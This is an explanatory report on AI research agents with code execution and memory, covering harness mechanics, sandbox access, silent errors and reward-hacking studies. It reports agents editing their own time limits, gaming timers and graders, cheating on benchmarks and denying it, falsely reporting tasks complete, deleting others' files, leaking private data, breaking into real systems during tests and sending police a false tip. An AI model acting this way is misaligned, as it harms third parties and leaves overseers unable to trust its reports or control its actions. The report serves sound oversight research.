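# AI research agents with unrestricted code execution and persistent memory: reliability and oversight

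## What a research agent is and how it works

An AI research agent is software that uses a language model to work on a research task, such as analysing data, running experiments or proving theorems, by choosing one action after another. Many of these agents can run any code they write on a computer set aside for them, and can keep files and notes there for later use. These abilities let an agent work for a long time without a person's help. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes one agent that needed about five days to solve a problem in combinatorics and another that worked alone for 20 hours on a new proof in algebraic geometry. The same abilities let an agent save a wrong result and build on it for days, while the record of its work grows too long for anyone to read in full.

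### Model and harness

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. To generate text, software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the sequence and calls the model again. The model keeps nothing between calls, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the bare model as stateless. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the text in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can read at one time.

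The rest of the system is the *harness*, the ordinary software around the model that runs its commands, returns the outputs and manages its memory. The model and harness together make an *agent*, which works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the harness's jobs include controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when the work may stop. A wrong result can therefore come from a mistake in the model's reasoning or from a harness that left out information the model needed.

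The model acts through *tool calls*, which are requests in a fixed format that the harness can carry out, such as a request to run a script. A *run* is one attempt at a task, and its *trajectory* is the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript".

### One cycle, step by step

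Suppose a health agency wants to know whether emergency admissions rise on hot days. It gives an agent a folder with ten years of daily admissions from 40 hospitals, one file per hospital, and a file of daily temperatures in Fahrenheit. The example is fictional, but real agents work the same way.

The harness puts the agency's request, a list of tools and a description of the folder into the context window and calls the model. The model replies with a tool call that contains a Python script. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the text in the context window, and calls the model again on the longer text. This cycle repeats until the model replies with a message to the user and no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

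The script runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what code can reach. A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin notes that the one in Codex covers only the tool that runs shell commands, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

The script first converts the temperatures to Celsius and saves them over the original file. Then it loads the admissions. Three hospitals write their dates in an unusual format, and the script prints a warning for each, leaves it out and carries on. It estimates that admissions are 4.1% higher on hot days, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 7.6%, saves the estimates in heat.csv, prints a summary and ends without an error.

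This produces 30,000 characters of output, mostly details about individual hospitals. The harness passes only the first 5,000 and last 5,000 characters to the model, so the model doesn't see the three warnings in between. It reads the summary at the end and adds a line to its notes file saying that hot days raise admissions by 4.1% in all 40 hospitals, with details in heat.csv.

The notes file and heat.csv are now part of the agent's *external memory*, which is anything stored outside the context window that the agent can read later. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source harness, in a live test. OpenClaw has a file for long-term memory and a log for each day. The agent can rewrite the memory file and even its own operating instructions.

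Our agent moves on to air pollution and age groups. Each command and output lengthens the context, and near the limit the harness performs *compaction*, replacing older text in the context window with a shorter summary. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Its replacement for the old text includes an encrypted item, so a user who opens the record cannot read everything that the compaction kept. A milder method, which Anthropic calls tool-result clearing, drops old outputs that the agent could fetch again and keeps only a record that the call took place. OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compaction begins. In the hospital task, compaction removes the script, its output and the confidence interval from the window and leaves one sentence about a 4.1% effect.

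The next morning the agent starts a new session with an empty context window, and the harness loads the notes file. The model reads that hot days raise admissions by 4.1% in all 40 hospitals, and uses the figure to estimate how many extra beds the region needs. It can make this estimate without opening heat.csv or looking at the script again.

### Why long research needs both code and memory

The 40 files hold about 146,000 daily counts. If the model could only write text, it would have to read every count and do the arithmetic token by token to fit a regression to them. A script fits the regression in seconds and returns a few lines. Anthropic's engineers expect agents to keep needing the ability to run computations and handle stored state, according to *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a service for running agents over long periods.

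Whether an agent needs stored state depends a good deal on the length of the task. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 5,000 runs of agents repairing software bugs. The accumulated text filled an average of 1% to 16% of the context window, depending on the model, so an agent can probably do without notes on a task like that, but it needs them for research that lasts days. Bolin points out that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Models also use a long context less well than a short one. Anthropic describes this decline as gradual, with retrieval and reasoning becoming less precise as the text grows, so a larger window would ease the problem but not remove it.

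How much the agent must remember depends on what the rest of the task requires, and Mehrotra and colleagues show how to calculate the minimum. They put two histories that could have led to the present point in the same group if every possible continuation calls for the same answers after both. If there are N groups, the agent must retain at least log₂ N bits. In their example, an agent has explored a program at length and now only has to name the file to edit and choose whether a date should include a time zone. Four answers are possible, so two bits are enough, however long the exploration took.

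The bound assumes a list of the possible continuations, which a research agent doesn't have when its context is compacted. If the agency later asks which hospitals the 4.1% covers, the agent cannot answer from a summary that kept only the estimate. Anthropic's engineers say compaction in general has this problem, because it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need and the harness can recover discarded tokens only if it stored them somewhere.

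A model can fail at a step it could otherwise perform simply because it has lost information the step requires. Mehrotra and colleagues had four models store values and recall them later, with too little room to keep them all. On steps where the required value was missing, accuracy was 11.3% when the researchers added nothing, 0% when they added an irrelevant value of the same length, and 100% when they restored the right one.

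Some harnesses therefore keep the originals. The harness in *ProgramDistill* (2026) stores tool outputs in a separate folder, where the agent can reread them after they have left the window. Anthropic's service keeps an append-only log outside the window, and the agent can fetch any part of it. This works as long as the agent has a reason to look back. In the hospital task it has no reason to, because nothing in the note suggests that anything is wrong.

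### Event, observation and note

This report distinguishes what happened on the computer from the two accounts of it that the agent works with. The *event* is what happened, including every file that the code changed. The *observation* is what the harness showed the model of the event. The *note* is what the model wrote about the event, in its memory or in a report to the user. In the hospital task, the three differ as follows.

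| | Event | Observation | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the analysis | 37 | No count in the visible text | "All 40" |
| Effect of hot days | 4.1%, interval 0.6% to 7.6% | 4.1%, interval 0.6% to 7.6% | 4.1% |
| Temperature file | Celsius values replaced the Fahrenheit ones | Nothing | Nothing |

The warnings are missing because of clipping, which is common in real harnesses. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes the rule in one such harness. The model receives the whole output if it is no longer than a threshold B. Otherwise it receives the beginning, a notice with the full size and the location of the complete file, and the end. Clipping affects few steps, but many runs include at least one clipped output. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, found clipping in 518 of 56,164 observations, spread over 367 of 600 runs. Mehrotra and colleagues found clipped views in 20,839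 of 67,074 runs by OpenHands, another coding agent.

It is less clear how much harm this clipping does. Mehrotra and colleagues describe one run in which the agent edited a file without having seen a clipped line that needed to change, and the next test failed. They also found that the agent succeeded in 48.5% of runs when it went on to see such lines before it began to edit, and in 35.8% when it did not. But the gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each task, so the comparison does not establish that clipping caused the failures. The wording of the notice does seem to affect what the agent does next. When the harness in *TurnCost* added advice on how to recover the missing text, the agent's next action was a narrower query in 76.9% of cases, against 44.0% when the harness only marked the cut.

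Code can also change things without printing anything. In Anthropic's service, the harness sends the sandbox a tool name and an input and receives a string in return, which doesn't include changes the code made silently. The model in the hospital task wrote the line that overwrites the temperature file, but no output confirmed the change, the note omits it, and after compaction the script is no longer in the context window.

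The words "all 40" came from the agency's request, and nothing in the output supported them. *AI Agent Systems*, a survey (Xu, 2026), describes an agent loop in which each memory update uses the new state of the environment as well as the observation and the action. A model that writes its own notes has only the action it chose and what the harness showed it, and has to infer the rest.

An agent sometimes wrongly infers that its actions worked. In a live test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its own email setup, then reported that the secret was gone. Its owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. A day later, Ash published a post that presented the episode as a success. Anthropic's guide to evaluations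 illustrates the practical lesson with a flight-booking agent, whose outcome is whether the database holds a reservation, regardless of what the agent tells the customer.

An accurate note can also go out of date. If the agent repairs the three date formats on the second day and the estimate in heat.csv falls to 3.2%, the notes file will still contain 4.1% until someone changes it.

People who check an agent's work usually start from the trajectory, including its observations, but their record may contain less than the model saw. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tested whether a tighter limit on the length of tool outputs changed an agent's costs. The paper reports the test as inconclusive because its archive had kept only a 2,000-character preview of each output, which was not enough to establish whether any output had ever reached the limit.

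Anyone who relies on an agent's memory needs to know whether the stored result is right, whether anyone can check it, and what else the code changed. In the hospital task, the agent stored an estimate for 37 hospitals as an estimate for 40. A person could discover this from the full output if the harness kept it and they read the middle. The code also left the temperature file in Celsius under its old name, so the next script written for Fahrenheit will convert it again and turn a day of 35 °C into one of 1.7 °C.

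## What an agent can change when it can run any code

The script in the hospital task could overwrite the temperature file because it ran under an account with permission to write there. An operating system checks the account's permissions, not what the code is for. *Unrestricted execution* means that an agent may write and run any program, but what the program can change depends on the computer it runs on and what that computer connects to.

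### Four degrees of access

An agent with the narrowest access has only fixed tools, such as one for reading a column of data and one for fitting a regression, and each tool does what its programmer wrote. In a closed sandbox, the agent can run any code, but the code has no connection to the outside. Internet access lets the same code download software and send requests to other people's computers. With the widest access, the agent runs code on a real machine with credentials (passwords, keys and logged-in accounts) and can do nearly anything the machine's owner could do.

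| | Its data | Its software | Time and compute limits | The test that scores it | Outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools | Only through the operations on offer | No | No | No | Only those a tool reaches |
| Any code, closed sandbox | Every file the account can write to | Everything inside the sandbox | Yes, if the limits are in files inside the sandbox | Yes, if the test is inside the sandbox | No |
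| Any code, with internet | The same | The same, plus anything it can download | The same | The same, and it can look up published answers | Public websites and services |
| Real machine with credentials | The owner's files, and any backups within reach | The owner's programs | Also quotas and spending on the owner's accounts | Any test the owner could edit | Everything the credentials open, such as email and databases |

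Whether an agent can change its limits and tests depends on where they are kept. Suppose the health agency allows two hours for each analysis. If the limit is set in a script that the agent is editing, the agent can change the 2 to a 20. If the harness tracks the time from outside the sandbox and stops the process itself, code inside the sandbox cannot edit the limit. The agent can also edit a scoring script kept in its working folder.

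An agent that can run any code may destroy something by accident, or change the conditions of its own experiment so that the result no longer answers the question. Its code may also harm people and organisations that have nothing to do with the work.

### Accidental destruction

The file system doesn't record who still needs a file, so an agent that wants to delete one has to guess from names, dates and locations. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it filed no report. The damage is worse when no other copy exists, as in one research run where an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment.

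Nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public posts by users and sorts them with a language model. Of 3,607 reported incidents, 622 involved destructive actions, 237 unauthorised access and 45 tampering with tests. About 79% did negligible or minor damage, and 121 did severe damage that was irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified, and people have more reason to post about an agent that wiped a folder than about one that worked, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often agents do these things. It probably also understates test tampering, because users notice missing files more easily than altered tests.

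### A two-week test with real accounts

The live test by Shapira and colleagues, in which Ash reported that it had deleted a secret email, gave agents nearly the widest access in the table. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server, with 20 GB of persistent storage. The machines ran day and night and were connected to email and the chat service Discord. Ash and three other agents used the model Kimi K2.5, and two more used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had unrestricted access to the command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and could use their tools without limits. They were kept off the researchers' own computers, where the software would by default have had access to every file and password.

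Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail and found at least ten significant security breaches. The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, unless the request looked openly harmful. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 email records and later the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another disclosed a Social Security number and a bank account number that the researchers had planted in a fictional owner's mailbox. Other agents ran destructive commands or used up computing resources without limit.

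In several cases an agent reported a task as complete while the state of the system contradicted the report. Ash's reset affected only its own machine, so the secret email remained on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the email software by hand. Ash had asked for confirmation first, but from the researcher who wanted the email deleted, not from the account's owner. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have suggested changing the password that the email contained.

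The study shows that these failures can occur, but it was not designed to estimate how often they do. The participants were looking for weaknesses, and some of their attempts failed. For example, one agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. People also started most of the agents' actions, partly because the scheduling software often broke down. A research agent working alone on a folder of hospital data would meet fewer people trying to mislead it, but errors in its reports would also be less likely to be noticed because fewer people would be around.

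### Changing the conditions of one's own experiment

An early case is The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI published in 2024. It used language models to generate research ideas, run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. When some experiments exceeded the developers' time limits, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limits instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, its code kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in, and a third run filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

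The developers recommended strict sandboxing but also described a benefit of the loose set-up. When they forgot to create a results folder in one of their templates, the system detected the error and fixed it. To make such repairs, an agent needs much the same permission that would let it alter a sound experiment.

A time limit can control costs, but it can also be part of what an experiment measures. If a researcher compares two methods at two hours of computing each, and the agent gives one of them twenty hours without reporting it, the comparison is invalid even though every number in it is real.

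Newer models have interfered with measurements in subtler ways. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task in which the model had to speed up the training of a language model. Mythos Preview moved the computation into a part of the program that ran outside the timed section, so the clock recorded a large improvement although the training code was no faster. In a forecasting task, the same model found the data that the grader would use for scoring and trained its forecasting program on it. A good score is then weak evidence of how well the program would forecast anything new.

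Researchers call it *reward hacking*, or simply cheating, when an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent is counted as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table lists eight of the 20 models. The figures for the GPT models and both Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's front page, and the rest come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

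| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary greatly between models, even those from the same developer. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. These averages don't show how a model's cheating is spread across scenarios. A model could score about 4% by cheating in every run of one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. The first pattern would be much easier to guard against.

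Even the lowest rate adds up over a long project. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of runs, the chance of at least one cheat in 200 independent runs with similar temptations would be 1 − 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 80%. Real research tasks may offer more or fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios.

Cheating rates also depend on the task and the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so the pass rate alone would overstate their ability by more than half. One common method was looking up published solutions. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0%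 to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and in four models an instruction against cheating made it more common. A sandbox setting can remove a forbidden action that a prompt leaves available, though it is harder to say how much such limits help overall.

Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST, the US standards agency, that found it in 0.3% of the logs from the benchmark Cybench, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the gap comes from what each audit counted, since a share of all logs will be lower than a share of successful runs. NIST also warns that its reviewers may have missed cases, and describes its figures as what its current tool detected. A low published rate may therefore mean that the agents rarely cheated or that the audit missed cases. Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't settle the question. *Every frontier AI model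 the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

Agents can pick up cheating from work that other agents have stored. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents were given a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated, while 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat did not stop the spread, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing an example that an AI reviewer had rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared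 with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

A shared folder of scripts and results is a record of this kind. If one agent alters a test and leaves it there, later agents may treat it as an example to follow. Vaid's results suggest that whoever finds the altered test should move it where agents can't see it, not just mark it as wrong.

### Effects on outside parties

A sandbox can protect everyone outside it only if its settings are correct. These settings determine which folders code can open, which network connections it can make, which credentials it can use and how much computing power it gets. A mistake in them rarely causes an error message. A connection left open by accident works like any other, so the people in charge may not learn of it until they read what the agent did.

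Anthropic discovered such a mistake in July 2026. Its cybersecurity tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve secret text. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the internet connection on, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that provided the tests knew. In six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another's harmful code ran on 15 real systems outside the exercise.

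Anthropic found these three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs; no alarm had alerted it to them. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the next day, Anthropic had found all three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

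The AI agents that Anthropic relied on for the review missed another set of runs that had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

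Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it concluded that this reasoning did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real changed the model's behavior little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

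In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

The two explanations are compatible, since the models made bad decisions and the open connection allowed those decisions to affect real organisations. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It lists checks that could have revealed the problem sooner, including testing every route to the internet before the work began and monitoring the logs live. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor would have had time to intervene. Axios' *Anthropic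 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company temporarily paused some training and cybersecurity tests in response.

Correct isolation wouldn't have prevented an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The Institute no longer provides internet access as standard in such tests. Both sets of incidents come from exercises in which a model was told to attack something, with some of the usual safeguards off, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would do this while analysing data. They matter for research mainly because research agents often need the internet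 too, to find papers and install software.

Agents have also caused unwanted effects on outside systems during more ordinary tasks. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that required a fee or an access token, or got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. The web-fetching cases show that giving an agent a fixed tool doesn't guarantee that the tool's limits will hold.

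The same report describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent the police a false tip. The model had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip form saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was instructed never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, and a list of forbidden actions leaves the agent free to do anything the list's author didn't think of.

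The Philadelphia police dated the tip to 18 July. Their system flagged it as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic published the case on 9 October, 83 days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That delay includes both the time before anyone noticed and the time before anyone told the police. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

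## Silent errors: code that runs and gives a wrong answer

A *silent error* is a wrong result from code that finishes normally and gives no sign of failure. An agent can make one even if it stays inside its sandbox, follows every instruction and damages nothing. Often the code prints no warning. The hospital task is a borderline case because the script did print warnings, but the harness clipped them before the model could read them.

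### An example with no warning

Suppose a company asks an agent for last year's sales in the United States. The order file contains 412 American orders worth $1.86 million, all with "USA" in the country column. The agent's script keeps only rows where the country equals "United States", so no rows match. In pandas, the Python data library, the sum of an empty column is zero. The script prints 0 without raising an error, and the agent writes "no US sales" in its notes file.

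The computer carried out every step correctly; the mistake was guessing a country name without checking the names in the file. If the company had asked for the average order, pandas would have returned NaN ("not a number"), which at least looks odd. A partial match would be harder to spot. If clerks had typed "United States" on 35 of the orders, the script might have printed $140,000, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to doubt it.

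The same request could end in several other ways:

| Outcome | In the sales task |
|---|---|
| Crash | The script asks for a column that doesn't exist and stops with an error message |
| Honest "no result" | The agent reports that its filter matched no rows and that it could not establish US sales |
| Silent error | The script prints 0, and the agent reports that there were no US sales |
| Fabrication | The agent reports $2 million without having calculated it |
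| Defensible choice | The agent counts orders by delivery address, gets $1.79 million instead of $1.86 million, and states which address it used |

Silent errors are often mundane. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a clinical analysis that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) has a category for incorrect code from an agent that understood the task, such as a script that joins the right tables on the wrong column.

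The boundary between an error and a defensible choice is the hardest to draw, because two competent analysts can get different numbers from the same data. To deal with this, Li and Ho (2026) simulated the data for *GeneBench-Pro*, a set of 129 problems in genetics and biomedicine, so they knew how every number had arisen. They checked that any reasonable quality threshold led to the same grade, and that plausible but wrong analyses missed the target by a clear margin. Outside experts still found sound methods that the grader would have failed. One problem required a solver to assign each stretch of DNA to a single ancestry. A reviewer pointed out that weighting the possible ancestries by their probability was just as defensible, so Li and Ho changed the grading to accept it. By this standard, $1.79 million and $1.86 million are both acceptable answers to the company's question, while zero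 is an error.

Whether an error is silent also depends on the checks in place. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem et al., 2026) studied security repairs by seven agent frameworks, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini. It confirmed 170 cases in 1,030 runs in which the code passed the available tests but was still insecure. In one case, the agent had to fix a program that built a system command from outside input. The agent limited the input's length but left the dangerous command in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

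### When a search finds nothing

The zero in the sales task is a *false negative*, a failure to find something that exists. A faulty search returns the same empty table as a correct search for something that doesn't exist, so an agent can easily save the empty result as a finding.

An empty result is stronger evidence that data don't exist when the search was more likely to find them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company has US sales, and a filter with a guessed country name misses existing rows 30% of the time. The filter then returns nothing in 27% of cases because it missed real sales (0.9 × 0.3) and in 10% because there were none. Even after an empty result, the chance that the company has US sales is 27/37, or about 73%.

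*SilentProbe* (2026) tested how agents handle empty results from real online services. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended on a response with zero rows. The agent tried another search term in only 11 of those, and none of the 11 found anything. Agents that had searched for "information security" then tried "security", "cybersecurity" or "infosec", but the term the service accepted was "it". They had never seen the list of accepted terms and could not find the right one by guessing synonyms.

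The agents hedged most of their answers rather than simply reporting that nothing existed. One model did worse and invented a figure in eight of its runs, answering that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies after the tool had returned nothing. Hedging protects later work only if the agent records the doubt in its notes along with the result.

A search that returns results can mislead in the same way. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the search tools returned at most five results, a limit stated in their documentation. When a search returned five calendar events, the model treated them as the complete list. Some tools can flag a failed call as an error, but *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect that it has failed.

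### How often it happens: the Eurostat benchmark

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured silent errors directly. Its benchmark has 30 questions about European statistics, such as the gap between female and male unemployment. Each question names one of seven datasets from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Claude Sonnet 5 had to write a Python program that fetched the data and calculated the answer.

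An answer counted as exact only if the program ran, its output was valid, and the dataset, filters, values, unit and shape of the result (such as a single number or a ranking) were all correct. An answer was a silent error if the program ran and its output was valid, but at least one of those five components was wrong.

Necula compared four conditions:

- **A:** the model received the question and the required output format, and had one attempt.
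- **B:** it also received a card describing the dataset, with the codes for each category and the meaning of the units.
- **C:** it received the same card and could make up to two repairs. If a program broke a safety rule, crashed or printed output in the wrong format, the harness told the model what had gone wrong.
- **D:** it received the same card and had the same three attempts, but after a failure the harness just sent the original request again, without mentioning that anything had failed.

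Each question ran three times in each condition, which makes 90 runs per condition.

| Condition | Programs that ran | Exact answers | Silent errors | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: question only | 71 | 25 | 46 | 64.8% |
| B: with dataset card | 69 | 46 | 23 | 33.3% |
| C: card and diagnosed repairs | 90 | 69 | 21 | 23.3% |
| D: card and fresh attempts | 87 | 69 | 18 | 20.7% |

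Most of the improvement came from the card. Answers with wrong filters fell from 39 in condition A to four in condition B. Without the card, the model had to guess how Eurostat codes each category, as the agent in the sales task did when it guessed "United States".

The share of silent errors fell further, from 33.3% to about 20%, mostly because extra attempts turned programs that had failed visibly into correct answers, which increased the total. The number of silent errors fell only slightly, from 23 to 21 or 18. A new attempt began only when a check detected a failure, and silent errors by definition pass those checks.

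Telling the model what had gone wrong made little difference. With a diagnosis, 14 of 20 retried runs ended in an exact answer (70%), compared with 10 of 15 (67%) when the model made a fresh attempt without one. One probable reason is that a second draft can avoid many of the failures by chance. In condition B, 15 of the 21 programs that failed had imported a Python module that the safety checker forbade. The diagnoses also covered only the mechanics of the program, such as forbidden modules, so they didn't help when the model had chosen the wrong unit.

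The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from diagnoses, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in exact answers between C and D runs from −12.2 to 13.3 percentage points. Feedback that compared the answer with a specification of the question might help more than an error message does.

Conditions C and D together left 39 silent errors: 15 wrong shapes, 13 wrong units, six wrong values and five wrong filters. Unit errors can be large. A rise in unemployment from 5% to 6% is an increase of one percentage point, or 20%, and a program that confuses the two will still run without raising an error.

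A grader can create apparent errors, as happened in Necula's first version of the test. The instructions did not specify which label a ranking should use for each country, and the grader rejected answers that used "geo" instead of "code". Condition C scored 53.3% with those instructions and 76.7% after they were revised to specify the full format.

These rates come from one model, tested with extended reasoning switched off and the right dataset named in every question. Reasoning might lower the rates, and having to find the dataset would probably raise them. Silent errors were also common in a larger test, *Fail Loudly* (2026). An agent that repeatedly checked its own work made them on 405 of 1,054 data-analysis tasks, and a system with stricter checks made them on 289.

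### Why agreement between runs proves little

A cheap way to check a result is to run the agent again and see whether it gets the same answer. The value of this check depends on how often several runs agree on a wrong answer:

odds of being right after agreement = odds before × P(runs agree if right) ÷ P(runs agree if wrong)

Suppose an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and five runs agree 90% of the time when it is right. If mistakes are random, the runs might agree on the same answer only once in 1,000 cases when it is wrong, so agreement raises the odds that the answer is right to 900 to 1. If the mistake comes from a misreading that the model makes almost every time, the runs might agree in 60% of the cases when the answer is wrong. Agreement then raises the odds to only 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance of being right.

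Coding agents often seem to be closer to the second case. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt to fix 50 software bugs five times each, and checked their fixes with each project's tests. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run, but only 44% passed. All five of its fixes failed on 19 bugs, compared with about three expected if every run had the same independent 56% chance of failing. The same happened on 33 bugs for Llama 4 Maverick, seven for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini more often ended a run without submitting anything, which at least lets the user know the bug is still there.

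Claude's results give a rough idea of how well consistency across runs predicts a correct fix. All five of its fixes passed on 27 bugs and all five failed on seven. When all five had the same outcome, they were right in 27 of 34 cases (79%), compared with 65% for a single run. For GPT-5 the equivalent figure is at most 54%, because its 111 successful runs are enough for five passes on at most 22 bugs.

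Mehta describes the repeated wrong fixes as nearly identical, but the measurements support this less clearly. Wrong fixes for the same bug had an average text overlap of 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated bugs. Two fixes for one bug usually change the same part of a program, so they would overlap more than unrelated fixes even if they were wrong in different ways. GPT-5's fixes also appear to be about as similar across all bugs (0.29) as across the bugs it always got wrong (0.27), so similarity between runs is a poor guide to whether they are right.

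In one case, the astronomy library Astropy converted a certain kind of table data into another type without telling the user. The correct fix was to remove the four lines that did this. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning. GPT-5 misread the bug report in the same way and also failed five times, so a second opinion from another company's model would have made the wrong fix look more trustworthy.

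Eight of the 50 bugs went unsolved by every model on every run, and on seven bugs at least three of the four models produced five failed fixes each. But on 16 other bugs only one model did this, so comparing different models is still a better check than repeating the same one. Changing only the harness may help less, since Bai and colleagues found similar insecure repairs across frameworks that shared a model.

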